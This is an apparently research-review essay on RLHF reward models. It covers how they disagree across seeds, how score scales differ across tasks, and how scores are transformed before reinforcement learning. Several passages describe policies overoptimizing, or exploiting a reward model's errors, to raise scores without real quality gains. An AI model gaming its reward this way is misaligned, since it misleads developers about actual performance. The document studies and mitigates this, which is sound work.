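The correlation also indicates how often two reward models rank a pair of answers the same way. If their scores follow a joint normal distribution, the probability that they agree on a pair is $\tfrac12+\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which is about 80% for a correlation of 0.8 and 90% for 0.95.

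The developer should repeat the comparison on three sets of answers:

- Held-out pairs from the comparison data show whether the seeds agree on answers like those the models learned from. With two answers per prompt, centring leaves only the gap between the scores, so the developer compares the size and sign of the gaps.
- Several answers per prompt from the starting policy show how much the seeds agree where training begins.
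- Answers from the trained policy, sampled at several checkpoints, show whether disagreement grows. The comparison should include reward models that took no part in training that policy.

Comparing accuracy alone would miss most of the disagreement. Two reward models that are each 70% accurate could disagree on as many as 60% of pairs. If two models disagree on 1,000 of 5,000 test pairs, and each is equally likely to be right on any of those 1,000, their accuracies would typically differ by only about 0.6 percentage points, because their separate mistakes nearly cancel.

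### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a conversation helpfully, and summarizing news articles without adding false claims.

The pretraining seed set each of the five models' initial parameters and, because pretraining stopped before completing one pass over the corpus, also determined which text each model was trained on. Most developers can't test a change this large, since they usually start from a single published model and can vary only the fine-tuning seed.

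Accuracy on held-out data hardly changed with the seed. Across the three tasks and sizes, its standard deviation among the 25 models was between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. The researchers then sampled answers from a policy not yet trained with reinforcement learning, and each reward model chose the best of 16. The table shows how often two reward models chose the same answer on the two tasks that used human comparisons.

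| Task and model size | Held-out accuracy | Same choice, same pretraining seed | Same choice, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220M | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 70% | 45% |
| Reddit summaries, 770M | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 65% | 39% |
| Reddit summaries, 3B | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 57% | 40% |
| Conversation, 220M | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 62% | 41% |
| Conversation, 770M | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 58% | 41% |
| Conversation, 3B | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 55% | 44% |

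Reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best answer more than half the time at every size. Two models choosing at random would agree 6% of the time. Larger models were more accurate but did not consistently agree more often. With different pretraining seeds, agreement fell slightly with size for Reddit summaries and rose slightly for conversation. When only the fine-tuning seed differed, larger models agreed less often on both tasks.

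These figures overstate the disagreement, because two reward models can choose different answers that both models score highly. Eisenstein and colleagues also recorded how each model scored the others' choices. For Reddit summaries at 3 billion parameters, choosing the best of 16 raised the average score from 0.67 to 2.45 under the reward model that made the choice, to 2.26 under other models with the same pretraining seed, and to 2.02 under models with different pretraining seeds. The gain under models with different pretraining seeds was therefore 76% of the gain under the model that made the choice. Across the six rows of the table, this share was 75% to 81%, compared with 89% to 95% for models with the same pretraining seed.

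These shares are also rough estimates of $\rho$. If two reward models have a correlation of 0.8, an answer that one scores a standard deviation above average will, on average, score 0.8 standard deviations above average on the other. Estimating $\rho$ from how often the models ranked pairs of answers the same way gives similar values, 0.77 to 0.83 for different pretraining seeds and 0.90 to 0.95 for the same one. So roughly a fifth of the spread in scores within a prompt depended on the full set of seeds, and a tenth or less on the fine-tuning seed alone. A developer who varies only the fine-tuning seed will probably underestimate the disagreement by at least half.

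### Why disagreement grows during training

Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the Reddit policies every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They used Spearman rank correlation to measure how well pairs of reward models agreed on the ranking of those answers. The correlation fell as training went on, and it fell most when the KL penalty was weak. It was substantially lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds.

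The selection effect described earlier explains part of this. Training favours answers that the reward model in use overrates, so the policy becomes fitted to that model's errors. Reward models trained with other seeds share only some of those errors, so they agree with it less and less as training continues.

The correlation can also fall without any growth in disagreement if training makes the policy's answers more alike in quality. Suppose that at the start, the variance within a prompt consists of 0.8 that is common to all the reward models and 0.2 that is disagreement, so $\rho$ is 0.8. If the common part then falls to 0.2 and the disagreement stays at 0.2, $\rho$ falls to 0.5. A developer should therefore report $D$ and $V$ at each checkpoint as well as $\rho$.

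Other results show that more similar answers don't fully explain the growing disagreement. A much larger reward model scored the final summaries. With a strong KL penalty, policies trained against a single 220-million-parameter reward model averaged −0.97. Weakening the penalty raised this to −0.40, and weakening it further lowered it to −1.78. The last set of policies had moved a long way towards answers that a different reward model scored lower than the originals. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the score was still rising at the weakest penalty. However, the scoring model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors.

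### Ten heads on one network

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) report disagreement that looks much larger. Ten reward models scored the preferred answers in four RewardBench categories. The variance of the ten scores for a single answer ranged from about 3 to 14, with a median above 3 in every category.

The ten reward models share one network, according to the paper's appendix, although the paper describes them as independently trained. The researchers trained one reward model, based on Gemma-2B-it, until its loss reached 0.3. They then froze the network, attached nine more output layers, or heads, and trained only the ten heads. Each head is a list of 2,048 weights that turns the network's internal state into a score. All ten models therefore compute the same representation of an answer and differ only in how they weight it.

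The measured variance could be too low or too high. It could be too low because sharing a network removes the differences in representation that separate full reward models, and those differences were important in the T5 experiment. But the heads also trained for only half a pass over the data at a very low learning rate, so each weight could move by only about 0.01. That is no more than the typical size of the random values that such heads start from, so much of the measured variance may be left over from initialization.

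The raw variances also include differences in the arbitrary constant that each head adds to all of a prompt's scores. If part of the internal state is the same for both answers to a prompt, its contribution to their scores cancels out in the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss therefore doesn't push the heads' weights on that part to agree, even though those weights still affect each score.

Banerjee and colleagues anticipated this objection and calculated the variance of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. It was well above zero, so the heads differed by more than constants. But if one head's scores were double another's, their gaps would also differ, even though both heads would rank every answer identically. The missing figure is $V$, the spread of each head's scores over several answers to the same prompt. Without it, we can't tell from a variance of 3 or 14 whether the heads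 would train different policies.

### Recent reward models

*Helping or Herding?* used T5 models, which are now old, and more recent work often reports accuracy for each seed without measuring disagreement on individual answers. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) reports results for several training objectives with three seeds each. Standard Bradley-Terry reward models ranked 74.3%, 74.9% and 74.6% of pairs correctly. Two other objectives had averages within 0.1 points of Bradley-Terry's, a much smaller difference than the 0.6-point range across Bradley-Terry's seeds. Two more were less accurate than Bradley-Terry at every seed, by about a point on average.

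The seed also changed the average absolute gap between two answers' scores, which ranged from 1.45 to 1.57 among the three Bradley-Terry models, a difference of 8%. If all the scores differed by that same factor, reward variance would be about 18% higher, and with a fixed KL coefficient the policy could move further from its starting point. Two reward models that rank answers identically, and are therefore equally accurate, can thus produce somewhat different training runs.

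Reward models with similar benchmark scores can also have different strengths for reasons other than the seed. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found this by varying the frozen network layer the reward model used and the comparisons it was trained on. Retraining on checked outputs from the policy improved best-of-n selection of image captions but lowered benchmark accuracy, which is another reason to measure agreement on the policy's own answers.

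### When the same model gives a different score

Disagreement between seeds is only meaningful if it is larger than the variation from scoring the same answer twice with the same model. A trained reward model should give the same score each time, but in practice it may not. The RewardBench team investigated an extreme case in the Interconnects newsletter post *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*. A user had tested one model on 985 pairs with batch sizes (the number of texts processed together) of 1, 2 and 3, and got accuracies of 0.429, 0.476 and 0.480, respectively.

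Nothing about the model had changed. The software pads or cuts texts to fit them into a batch, which can shift the position where it reads the score. The hardware may also round intermediate results differently. The team found a bug in another model, which gave five copies of the same text scores between −1.98 and −2.74.

The case was also unusually fragile because the user had tested a cost model, built to score harm, on general preferences with the wrong prompt format. Its average scores for preferred and rejected answers were less than 0.1 apart, so small changes could reverse a ranking. With the correct format and better handling of padding and truncation, its accuracy stayed between 0.452 and 0.461 for batch sizes from 1 to 20. The accuracy of a stronger reward model, with an average gap of 2.6, ranged from 0.764 to 0.776. According to Interconnects, an error of 1% to 3% is to be expected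 in most results of this kind. That is as large as the differences in accuracy between seeds, so a developer should fix the batch size and rescore some answers before comparing seeds.

Language models that act as judges vary more. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison with the same model version and the temperature at zero, a setting meant to remove randomness. The verdict (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled, as they did with reward-model accuracy.

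Other judge studies deliberately sample with some randomness. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each answer and found that even the best judges departed from their own most common rating about a quarter of the time. Ratings also clustered near the top of the scale, so a small change could create or break a tie. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge's verdicts were 86% consistent when repeated, while different judges agreed only 76% of the time. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures agreement with people separately.

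A judge's inconsistency affects training differently from a reward model's seed. If the judge's errors are random each time it scores an answer, they add noise to individual updates but largely average out over a long run. A reward model's seed is fixed before policy training begins, so a model that overrates a certain kind of answer does so every time, and the policy can learn to exploit the error. The choice of judge can have a similar effect, because a judge's consistent preferences also stay the same throughout training.

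### Differences between final policies

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) replicated OpenAI's early work on Reddit summaries using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they ran four seeds through to the final policy.

The level of the scores was indeed arbitrary in their reward models. At 2.8 billion parameters, the mean score had a standard deviation of 2.39 across seeds, while the standard deviation of scores over all the validation answers within one model averaged only 1.36. Raw scores from different seeds would therefore appear to disagree greatly, even though the models' accuracies had a standard deviation of just 0.3 percentage points.

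Accuracy varied more across seeds on summaries of news articles, which were missing from the reward models' training data. For the 1-billion-parameter models, average accuracy was almost the same on Reddit posts and news (62.8% and 62.7%), but the standard deviation rose from 0.2 to 1.3 points. This may be because seeds matter more on unfamiliar text, or because the news test was smaller. The largest models showed no such increase.

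The policies differed far more than you would expect from the reward models' accuracy. Two of the four 1-billion-parameter PPO runs overoptimized badly, reaching KL divergences of about 50 and 85. They earned higher training rewards than the other two, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of their summaries were strings of words with no spaces between them.

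We cannot tell which stage caused these failures. Huang and colleagues released their models under the same four seed numbers for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO, so the starting policy, the reward model and the reinforcement learning run appear to have changed together. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) has the same limitation. It repeated every stage of post-training with three seeds and found that the resulting models could give different answers and receive different rewards, but each later stage started from a model trained with the same seed.

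Reinforcement learning can produce large differences between policies even with a fixed reward. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 copies of GPT-2 with ordinary PPO, all using the average of their ten reward heads as the reward, so none of the variation between policies came from the reward model's seed. A separate, larger reward model gave the policies a mean score of 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.28 between policies. About 29% of them scored below the untrained policy.

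*Why2Speak* (2026) found something similar when it compared two reward objectives, with three training runs each, on how strongly the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for one objective, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 for the other. With only one run of each, either objective could have looked better, depending on the seeds.

The test also adds noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each without retraining them and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points in accuracy. The spread was largest on small tests such as AIME'24, which has only 30 questions. Using more questions reduces this noise but not the variation between training runs. In a fine-tuning experiment, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that training variation was about twice the error bar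 that researchers usually quote for a test score.

### Separating the reward model's seed from the training run's

A crossed design can separate variation caused by the reward model's seed from variation caused by the reinforcement learning seed. The developer trains several reward models with different seeds, then trains policies against every reward model using the same set of reinforcement learning seeds. The starting policy, prompts and settings stay the same. In an invented example with three reward models and three reinforcement learning seeds, each of the nine cells gives the final policy's win rate as judged by people.

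| Reward model | RL seed 1 | RL seed 2 | RL seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 62% | 64% | 62% |
| B | 52% | 57% | 53% | 54% |
| C | 59% | 57% | 58% | 58% |

Each row uses a single reward model, so differences within a row come from the training run. The variances within the three rows are 4, 7 and 1, which average 4, so the standard deviation between runs is 2 points.

The row means have a variance of 16. Some of that is also run noise, because each mean is based on only three runs. With $L$ runs per reward model, the estimate for the reward model's seed is

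$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{reward model}}=\text{variance of row means}-\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{L}=16-\frac{4}{3}\approx 14.7,$$

which is a standard deviation of 3.8 points. In this example, the reward model's seed accounts for 79% of the variance in a single policy's result. The column means, 57%, 58.7% and 58.3%, are close together, so no reinforcement learning seed was especially good or bad for every reward model.

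A developer who used the same seed number for both stages would see only the diagonal results of 60%, 57% and 58%. These look stable, even though reward model B is usually much worse. With other seeds, the diagonal might exaggerate the variation. In either case, the developer couldn't tell which stage caused the variation.

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, an earlier version of the ten-head work, came close to this design by running PPO four times with each of ten heads, for a total of 40 policies. Four runs per head are enough to separate the variance due to the heads from the variance due to the PPO runs, even if the reinforcement learning seeds differ from head to head. But Banerjee and Gopalan report only the variance across all 40 policies, which was 0.06 for ordinary PPO. Testing the untrained policy 40 times gave a variance of only 0.002, so test noise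 explains little of the 0.06. The rest could come from the heads or from the PPO runs.

The number of reward models matters more than the number of runs for each. With three reward models, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the row means extends from about half the estimate to six times it. With six, the upper end falls to about 2.5 times the estimate. If the budget allows 12 runs, two runs with each of six reward models will usually give a better estimate of the seed's effect than four runs with each of three.

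The same runs can show how closely each policy has fitted its own reward model. The developer uses every reward model to score the starting and final policies' answers to the same prompts, then calculates the gain under each model. The arbitrary constants cancel because each gain compares answers to the same prompt. If a policy gains 2 points under its own reward model and 1.5 under the others, 75% of the gain carries over.

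Best-of-n sampling can serve as a first test that takes much less compute than reinforcement learning. If every reward model scores the same saved answers, any difference in which answers are selected comes from the reward models, because there is no training run to add noise. People can then judge whether the differences matter. This test covers only answers the starting policy already gives, and the reward models may disagree more on answers it learns to give during training.

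## Comparing scores across tasks

An RLHF run usually mixes mathematics, conversation, safety and other tasks, and the same reward model scores them all. A score of 3, or a one-point gap between two answers, may not mean the same thing for proofs as for chat replies. An algorithm that treats the scores as comparable can reinforce poor answers on one task or draw most of its update from another.

### Why scores differ between tasks

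The Bradley-Terry loss compares only answers to the same prompt, so it does not determine the per-prompt constant $C(x)$. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows that changing these constants can move the share of score variance that lies between prompts anywhere from zero to almost one without changing the loss. A high average score on mathematics prompts could therefore mean that the policy is good at mathematics, or only that those prompts have high constants.

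The spread of scores is less arbitrary, because the gap between two answers' scores reflects how consistently people prefer one to the other. If labelers prefer the correct solution 95% of the time, the gap that best fits their choices is $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9. If they prefer one poem to another 60% of the time, the gap is about 0.4. Spread also depends on how much the policy's answers differ in quality and on whether the reward model can distinguish them.

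Reward models' error rates differ across tasks because some tasks have noisier labels, fewer comparisons or mistakes that are harder to spot. Even the top-scoring reward model on RewardBench 2 had uneven scores across the benchmark's domains.

### Peng and colleagues' advantage model

Peng, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, examined a reward model trained on Tencent's own comparisons, which covered 61 tasks. Its score distributions for question answering and code generation were visibly different, and its average scores varied markedly across the other tasks. They published plots but not the means and standard deviations. They had expected the distributions to be similar, although pairwise training gives no reason to expect this. They worried that the policy would carry habits from high-scoring tasks into others, for example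 by answering ordinary questions in the style of code.

Their remedy, the advantage model, learns a score $a(x,y)$ that represents how much better an answer is than the policy's expected answer to that prompt. With $a_w$ and $a_l$ for the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, the loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma(a_w-a_l)+\log\sigma(m-a_w)+\log\sigma(m+a_l)\bigr],\qquad m=2.5.$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two penalize preferred answers that score far above zero and rejected answers that score far below it.

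These extra terms constrain both the level and the spread of the scores. For any given gap, they are smallest when the two scores lie equally far above and below zero, so $C(x)$ is no longer free. If every labeler prefers the same answer, the Bradley-Terry loss alone keeps falling as the gap widens, but the full loss is smallest at a gap of $2m/3$, or 1.67. That gap implies an 84% preference, even though the labelers were unanimous.

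The new loss barely raised accuracy, from 69.3% to 69.4% on HH-RLHF and from 74.8% to 75.3% on Tencent's data. Calibration error, the average difference between predicted and observed preference rates, fell from 4.7 to 3.5 points on HH-RLHF and from 5.4 to 3.8 on Tencent's data. The ordinary reward model had been overconfident, so shrinking the gaps between its scores would have improved calibration even if the level of the scores had stayed the same.

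Peng and colleagues then trained a 176-billion-parameter policy with PPO for 100 steps. They used GPT-4 to compare the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's on general test prompts and held-out prompts from the supervised fine-tuning data.

| Reward used in PPO | General prompts: wins / losses | Fine-tuning prompts: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 12.7% / 12.6% | 16.9% / 29.3% |
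| Advantage model | 14.9% / 10.4% | 9.7% / 8.4% |
| Advantage model with selective rehearsal | 15.8% / 9.8% | 10.3% / 8.0% |

Selective rehearsal adds supervised training on some of the starting policy's high-scoring answers. It helped a little, but most of the improvement came from the advantage model, mainly because it prevented the losses on fine-tuning prompts.

The experiment doesn't show that differences between tasks caused those losses. Smaller gaps also weaken the reward relative to the KL penalty, so the policy may have moved less. Ties on the fine-tuning prompts rose from 54% to 82%, which fits that explanation, but ties on the general prompts stayed at about 75%. Normalizing the ordinary scores with a moving average did not stabilize training, but if one average covered every task, the differences between tasks would have remained. Peng and colleagues do not report a run with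 a separate baseline for each prompt, which would have shown whether differences in score level were the problem.

### Measurements on newer reward models

Newer reward models still score answers at an arbitrary overall level that varies from prompt to prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to score answers to the 519 validation prompts of HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated answers. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in scores, compared with about zero for human ratings of the same answers. The shares were 46% and 50% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which rated each answer directly, so the problem isn't limited to pairwise training.

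For five of the six reward models, a fixed score cutoff that kept 30% of answers in one half of the older HelpSteer dataset kept 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may be because the HelpSteer2 answers were better, since they came from different sources.

These figures compare prompts, and differences between whole tasks may be smaller because the constants partly average out. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn prompts by length, all the released models they tested gave lower average scores to answers to the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings hardly differed. Two splits by topic changed the average by less than 0.15 standard deviations. *Fixing It in Post* (2025), which compares post-training datasets, also found fairly similar reward distributions across task categories. Scores for mathematics and coding were mostly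 non-negative, and low scores were only slightly more common for creative writing and advice. The large disparities in Peng and colleagues' data are therefore not universal.

The level of a reward model's scores is sometimes meaningful. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) found that a language model's average reward on a prompt is predictable. It suggests that reward models may learn a shared scale because their training data have many prompts and few answers to each. Levels can also help developers select training data. On HelpSteer, where people rated answers to some prompts higher than others, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used each of six reward models to select the top 30% of answers. Subtracting each prompt's average score first made the selected answers worse for all six, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale of 0 to 4.

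Training on absolute ratings should make score levels more comparable, but the evidence is mixed. *WildReward* (2026) reports that its model, trained on ordered satisfaction levels, compares answers across prompts much better than Bradley-Terry models. In the HelpSteer selection test, however, the answers this model kept had an average rating of 3.24, within the 3.20 to 3.33 range of the other six models.

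The level depends on the answer's text as well as the prompt. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, answers to the same original prompt still received similar scores. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the between-prompt share hardly changed, from 53% to 52%. If code-like text scores highly whatever the question, a policy could raise its score by writing chat replies that look like code. A baseline for each prompt would not prevent this, because the bonus would differ between answers to the same prompt. Such a bonus could cause the transfer of habits that worried Peng and colleagues, though neither paper tested this in training.

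*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) shows both effects in the same Skywork model. The researchers scored identical answers under two versions of a prompt that differed only in a demographic attribute. Answers written for the "white" version scored 0.331 higher under that version than under the "black" one, and answers written for the "black" version scored 0.153 higher under the "white" one. The average of the two differences, 0.242, is a change in level that a per-prompt baseline removes. The remaining 0.089 of the larger difference is a bonus for answers that match the prompt version, which GRPO would still reward.

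### A batch with two tasks

Suppose half the answers in a batch are for mathematics, with a mean score of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other half are for chat, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 4. The pooled mean is 2.5. The pooled variance is the average variance within tasks, 8.125, plus the variance between the task means, 12.25, so the pooled standard deviation is 4.51.

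We compare a below-average mathematics answer with an above-average chat answer. For the last row, we assume that every prompt has its task's mean and spread.

| | Mathematics answer scored 5.5 | Chat answer scored 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Position within its task | 1 standard deviation below the mean | 1 standard deviation above the mean |
| Advantage after standardizing the pooled batch | +0.66 | +0.11 |
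| Advantage after subtracting the prompt's mean | −0.5 | +4 |

Standardizing the pooled batch gives the worse-than-average mathematics answer six times the advantage of the better-than-average chat answer. A mathematics answer would have to score seven standard deviations below its task's mean to get a negative advantage, while about 81% of chat answers get one if scores are normally distributed.

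A shared baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, so it does less damage than it seems to. But each step uses only a few samples, and here the baseline makes almost any sampled mathematics answer more likely. The average squared advantage for mathematics is 50 times what it would be if the baseline were the task's own mean, and the excess is noise. PPO's value function can remove much of this noise if it learns to predict each task's average score.

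Subtracting each prompt's mean corrects the signs of the advantages but leaves the eightfold difference in spread. Chat answers make up half of the batch but supply 89% of the total absolute advantage, and dividing the whole batch by one standard deviation would not change that share. The difference in spread also affects the final policy. With $\beta=1$, the exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of an answer one standard deviation above the mean, relative to an average answer, by 1.6 in mathematics and by 55 in chat.

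The eightfold difference is an error if it doesn't match how people actually choose. A typical gap between two answers to the same prompt is 0.7 in mathematics and 5.7 in chat, so the reward model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 67% of the time in mathematics and over 99% of the time in chat. If people actually choose it 90% of the time in mathematics and 70% in chat, the mathematics gaps are too small and the chat gaps far too large. If they choose it 67% of the time in mathematics, the narrow spread is accurate, and widening it would give weak evidence too much weight.

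*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found a similar danger in GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. Removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers with a Bradley-Terry reward model, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact rewards.

### Scaling each task separately

Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole task is a compromise that equalizes the tasks while keeping differences between prompts within each task. Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested it in *GoLongRL* on nine long-document tasks with different rule-based rewards, including exact match, word overlap and ranking quality. They measured the average absolute advantage on each task, then divided the standard deviation of those nine averages by their mean. This ratio was 0.54 with only the prompt mean subtracted,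 0.34 with GRPO and 0.18 with one standard deviation per task.

More equal advantages improved performance modestly. With the full method from Lv and colleagues, which also gives more weight to rare successes on hard prompts, a 4-billion-parameter policy's benchmark average was 63.0, compared with 62.2 with GRPO. In *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), removing both per-task normalization and balanced sampling of tasks lowered the average from 57.6 to 56.1. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) used the same two techniques and reports steadier training than with GRPO, with similar reward growth. None of these comparisons measures the benefit of per-task scaling alone.

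*ReCal* (Yu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) normalizes advantages by dataset when training a router, a small language model that decides which larger models to consult before answering a question. The training data are 14,000 questions from two datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The reward combines answer correctness with format, the number of calls to other models and how evenly the router uses them. ReCal calculates a GRPO advantage for each part of the reward and adds these together, giving more weight to questions whose sampled answers earned widely varying rewards. It then subtracts the mean advantage for the question's dataset and divides by that dataset's standard deviation.

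The subtraction has no effect because each group's advantages already average zero. The division mostly corrects differences in scale that remain after GRPO's own division or that come from the extra weighting.

On seven question-answering datasets, ReCal's average accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 41.4% for an earlier router, Router-R1. Removing both the variance weighting and the dataset normalization lowered ReCal's score by 2.5 points, to 45.6%. For part of training, Router-R1 improved on Natural Questions while getting worse on HotpotQA, whereas ReCal improved on both. Yu and colleagues attribute this to one dataset's reward dominating, but they did not test dataset normalization alone.

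ReCal is weak evidence about RLHF because it doesn't use a learned reward model. Its main reward is word overlap with a known answer, which runs from 0 to 1 on both datasets and has no arbitrary constant. The datasets are also much more alike than mathematics and chat, since both contain factual questions. The results support rescaling when reward spreads differ, but they can't show whether it would help when a learned reward model is more reliable on some tasks than on others.

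### Checks for each task

To make these comparisons, a developer needs to label every training prompt by task and record four measurements for each task:

- **Mean score.** This matters most if the algorithm uses one baseline for the whole batch. It also prevents misreadings of the training curve. In the two-task example, raising the share of mathematics from 50% to 60% would raise the average reward by 0.7 without any change in the policy.
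- **Spread within prompts.** The developer should also calculate each task's share of the total absolute advantage, using the algorithm's final advantages, and compare it with the task's share of answers.
- **Accuracy on the policy's own answers.** People or a checker should label pairs from each task. The same pairs show whether the reward model's predicted preference rates are right for that task.
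- **Reward gain since the start of training.** Dividing the gain by the task's initial within-prompt standard deviation makes gains easier to compare. An independent measure of quality should accompany it.

Rare tasks need more data than a single batch provides. In GoLongRL's dataset, the two smallest tasks each have 120 of the 22,965 samples, so a batch of 128 prompts would contain fewer than one prompt from each on average. The developer should combine many batches before estimating the spread of scores on these tasks, and label extra pairs to estimate the reward model's accuracy on them.

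A task may be dominating training if its share of the advantage is far above its share of answers and independent results on other tasks stall or fall. Scale isn't the only possible cause. *QoQ-Med* (2025), which trained a model on several kinds of medical data, notes that domains with many samples can dominate under GRPO even though GRPO normalizes scores within each prompt. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) found that training on one domain can help or harm another. The developer can repeat a short run with the suspected task's advantages scaled down. If the other tasks recover, scale was probably part of the problem. Otherwise, the developer can try removing some of that task's prompts.

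If the score on a task keeps rising but independent measures of quality do not, the policy may be exploiting the reward model on that task. In Peng and colleagues' runs with the ordinary reward model, scores rose while the policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell. Exploitation is more likely if the reward model has low accuracy on the task, or if the policy's answers borrow the style of a higher-scoring task, such as using code blocks to answer ordinary questions.

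The overall reward can hide both problems. If the average chat score in the two-task example rises by 2 and the average mathematics score falls by 0.5, the batch average rises by 0.75. But the chat gain is half a standard deviation and may not be real, while the mathematics score has fallen by a full standard deviation.

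## Putting scores on a scale for reinforcement learning

A reward model's raw scores have an arbitrary level for each prompt, a scale that differs from one reward model to the next, and sometimes a few extreme values. Developers therefore usually transform the scores before training on them. Each transformation corrects one of these problems, and some make others worse. None can reverse the order of two answers to the same prompt, so they can't correct a reward model that ranks answers wrongly.

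### Centring on reference answers

The simplest transformation subtracts the score of a reference answer to the same prompt:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}}).$$

The per-prompt constant $C(x)$ appears in both terms and cancels, whereas InstructGPT's single shift for all prompts leaves it in place. The reference answer usually comes from the starting policy, so a positive centred score means the reward model gives the new answer a higher score than one from before training.

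Centring doesn't change which policy is best. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that centring alone made no difference to PPO's results. Centring matters mainly as preparation for the curved transformations below, which don't work properly on scores with an arbitrary level.

A single reference answer may be unusually good or bad, which shifts every centred score for that prompt. In practice this seems to do little harm. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) averaged over ten references per prompt by default, but a single reference worked about as well. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used a higher reference, the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on the prompt. They scored 64 answers to each prompt and trained two small models to predict the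 mean and standard deviation of those scores. For harmlessness, they used a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that" as the reference.

### Whitening and clipping

Whitening gives a batch of scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

$$\tilde r=\frac{r-\mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}.$$

Llama 2 (2023) whitened its combined safety and helpfulness scores to make training more stable and balance the reward against the KL penalty. Dividing every score by 4 has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the KL coefficient $\beta$ by 4. Whitening therefore lets a developer keep the same $\beta$ when switching to a reward model with a different scale. But if the standard deviation of the scores changes during training, the balance changes too.

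Whitening also applies one mean and one standard deviation to every prompt, which caused the problem in the earlier batch of mathematics and chat. Extreme scores cause another problem. Suppose a batch has scores of 2, 1, 0, −1 and 20, where the 20 is an error. The mean is 4.4 and the standard deviation is 7.9, so the whitened scores are −0.31, −0.43, −0.56, −0.69 and 1.98. The error puts every other answer below average and shrinks the gaps between them to about an eighth of their original size.

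Clipping limits this damage by replacing any score above a ceiling with the ceiling, and any score below a floor with the floor. With a ceiling of 3, the 20 becomes a 3. But all answers that scored above the ceiling then tie, so the policy can't learn which of them is best.

The ceiling also has to be fixed. When Fu and colleagues capped the reward at a fixed value in PPO, lower caps produced policies with higher win rates. But the policy collapsed when they clipped scores to within one standard deviation of a running mean. A likely reason is that the running mean rises as the policy learns to exploit the reward model, which raises the limits too.

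### Sigmoid and log-sigmoid shaping

Passing the centred score through a curve that flattens out limits high scores more smoothly. Fu and colleagues use the sigmoid, $\sigma(\tilde r)$, which under the Bradley-Terry model is the probability that a person would prefer the answer to the reference. Wang and colleagues use its logarithm, $\log\sigma(\tilde r)$. The table shows how much the reward rises when the centred score rises by 1.

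| Rise in centred score | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −5 to −4 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With both the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid, improving an answer that already scores far above the reference adds almost nothing to the reward. Improving a very bad answer raises the log-sigmoid reward almost as much as it raises the raw score, but hardly changes the sigmoid reward.

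Wang and colleagues derive the log-sigmoid from a goal. Suppose a developer wants the policy to give the starting policy's answers, but only the good ones, where "good" means that a person would prefer the answer to the reference. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer should then be proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x,y).$$

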